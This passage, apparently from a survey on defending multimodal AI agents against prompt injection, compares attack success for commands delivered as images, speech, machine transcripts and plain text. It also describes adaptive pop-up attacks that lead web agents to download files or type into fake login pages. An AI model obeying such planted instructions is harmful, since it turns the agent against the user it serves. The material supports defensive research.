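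The effect of images on refusals varies by model. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that attaching a blank image raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate by 54 percentage points, but raised attack success against Pixtral-12B from 48% to 81%. The effect of speech also varies. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) reports that one set of harmful requests succeeded against GPT-4o Realtime 57.9% of the time as audio and 44.4% as text, but against Qwen2.5-Omni 84.6% of the time as audio and 98.9% as text.

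### What this implies for captions and transcripts

A caption or transcript moves an attacker's words into text, the channel where the planner is usually most likely to follow instructions. If a poster contains an instruction and the perception model copies it into a caption, the planner may be more likely to follow it than if it had received the poster itself. This is an inference from the experiments, which didn't test a quarantine.

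Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B the same documents in three forms and measured how often it obeyed the commands to add a code or change the format:

- as page images, 1.11% of the time
- as text that software had read from those images, 41.80%
- as the original text, 70.96%

The software's transcripts contained errors, but the model still followed commands in them far more often than commands in the images. A perception model that only describes a page might leave the command out, so the risk depends on how much of the wording it repeats. By the same reasoning, transcribing a voicemail may make the planner more likely to follow an instruction planted in the audio.

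The inference applies only when the planner receives free text, not a typed output or a variable it can't read. The gap also concerns commands, and models don't necessarily give more weight to factual claims that arrive as text. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found no consistent preference when text and images disagreed about facts, but in *When Audio and Text Disagree* (2025), models strongly favoured text over contradictory audio.

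A designer could try to combine the two approaches by drawing the caption as a new image before passing it to the planner. This would remove the attacker's pixels while keeping the words out of the text channel. But the planner would then have to accept images, and none of these experiments shows how well the combination would work.

### Content that is already an image

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues say that Pictionary offers no protection when the untrusted content is already an image, such as a screenshot or a scanned document. The attacker's instruction is then already in the image channel, where Pictionary would have moved it. The attacker may also control the pixels, which the drawing program otherwise prevents.

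In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) show how weak other defences can be in that situation. They placed ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a notice that the user's session had expired, on copies of ten websites. An attacking model could revise each pop-up for up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defended agent. Across ten defences for agents that work only from screenshots, the attacks succeeded 91.87% of the time on average. An attack counted as successful if the agent completed the harmful action, such as downloading a file or typing into a fake login page.

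A defence that masks the suspicious part of an image can help, but only if it covers the pixels before the image encoder processes them, as the masking system for web pages does. Liu and colleagues blocked Qwen3-VL-8B's access to the part of its input that contained a command. This stopped the command completely when the input was text. When the input was an image, the model still carried out the command to add a code 46.9% of the time, compared with 53.1% without the block, because the encoder had already spread the information across the page.
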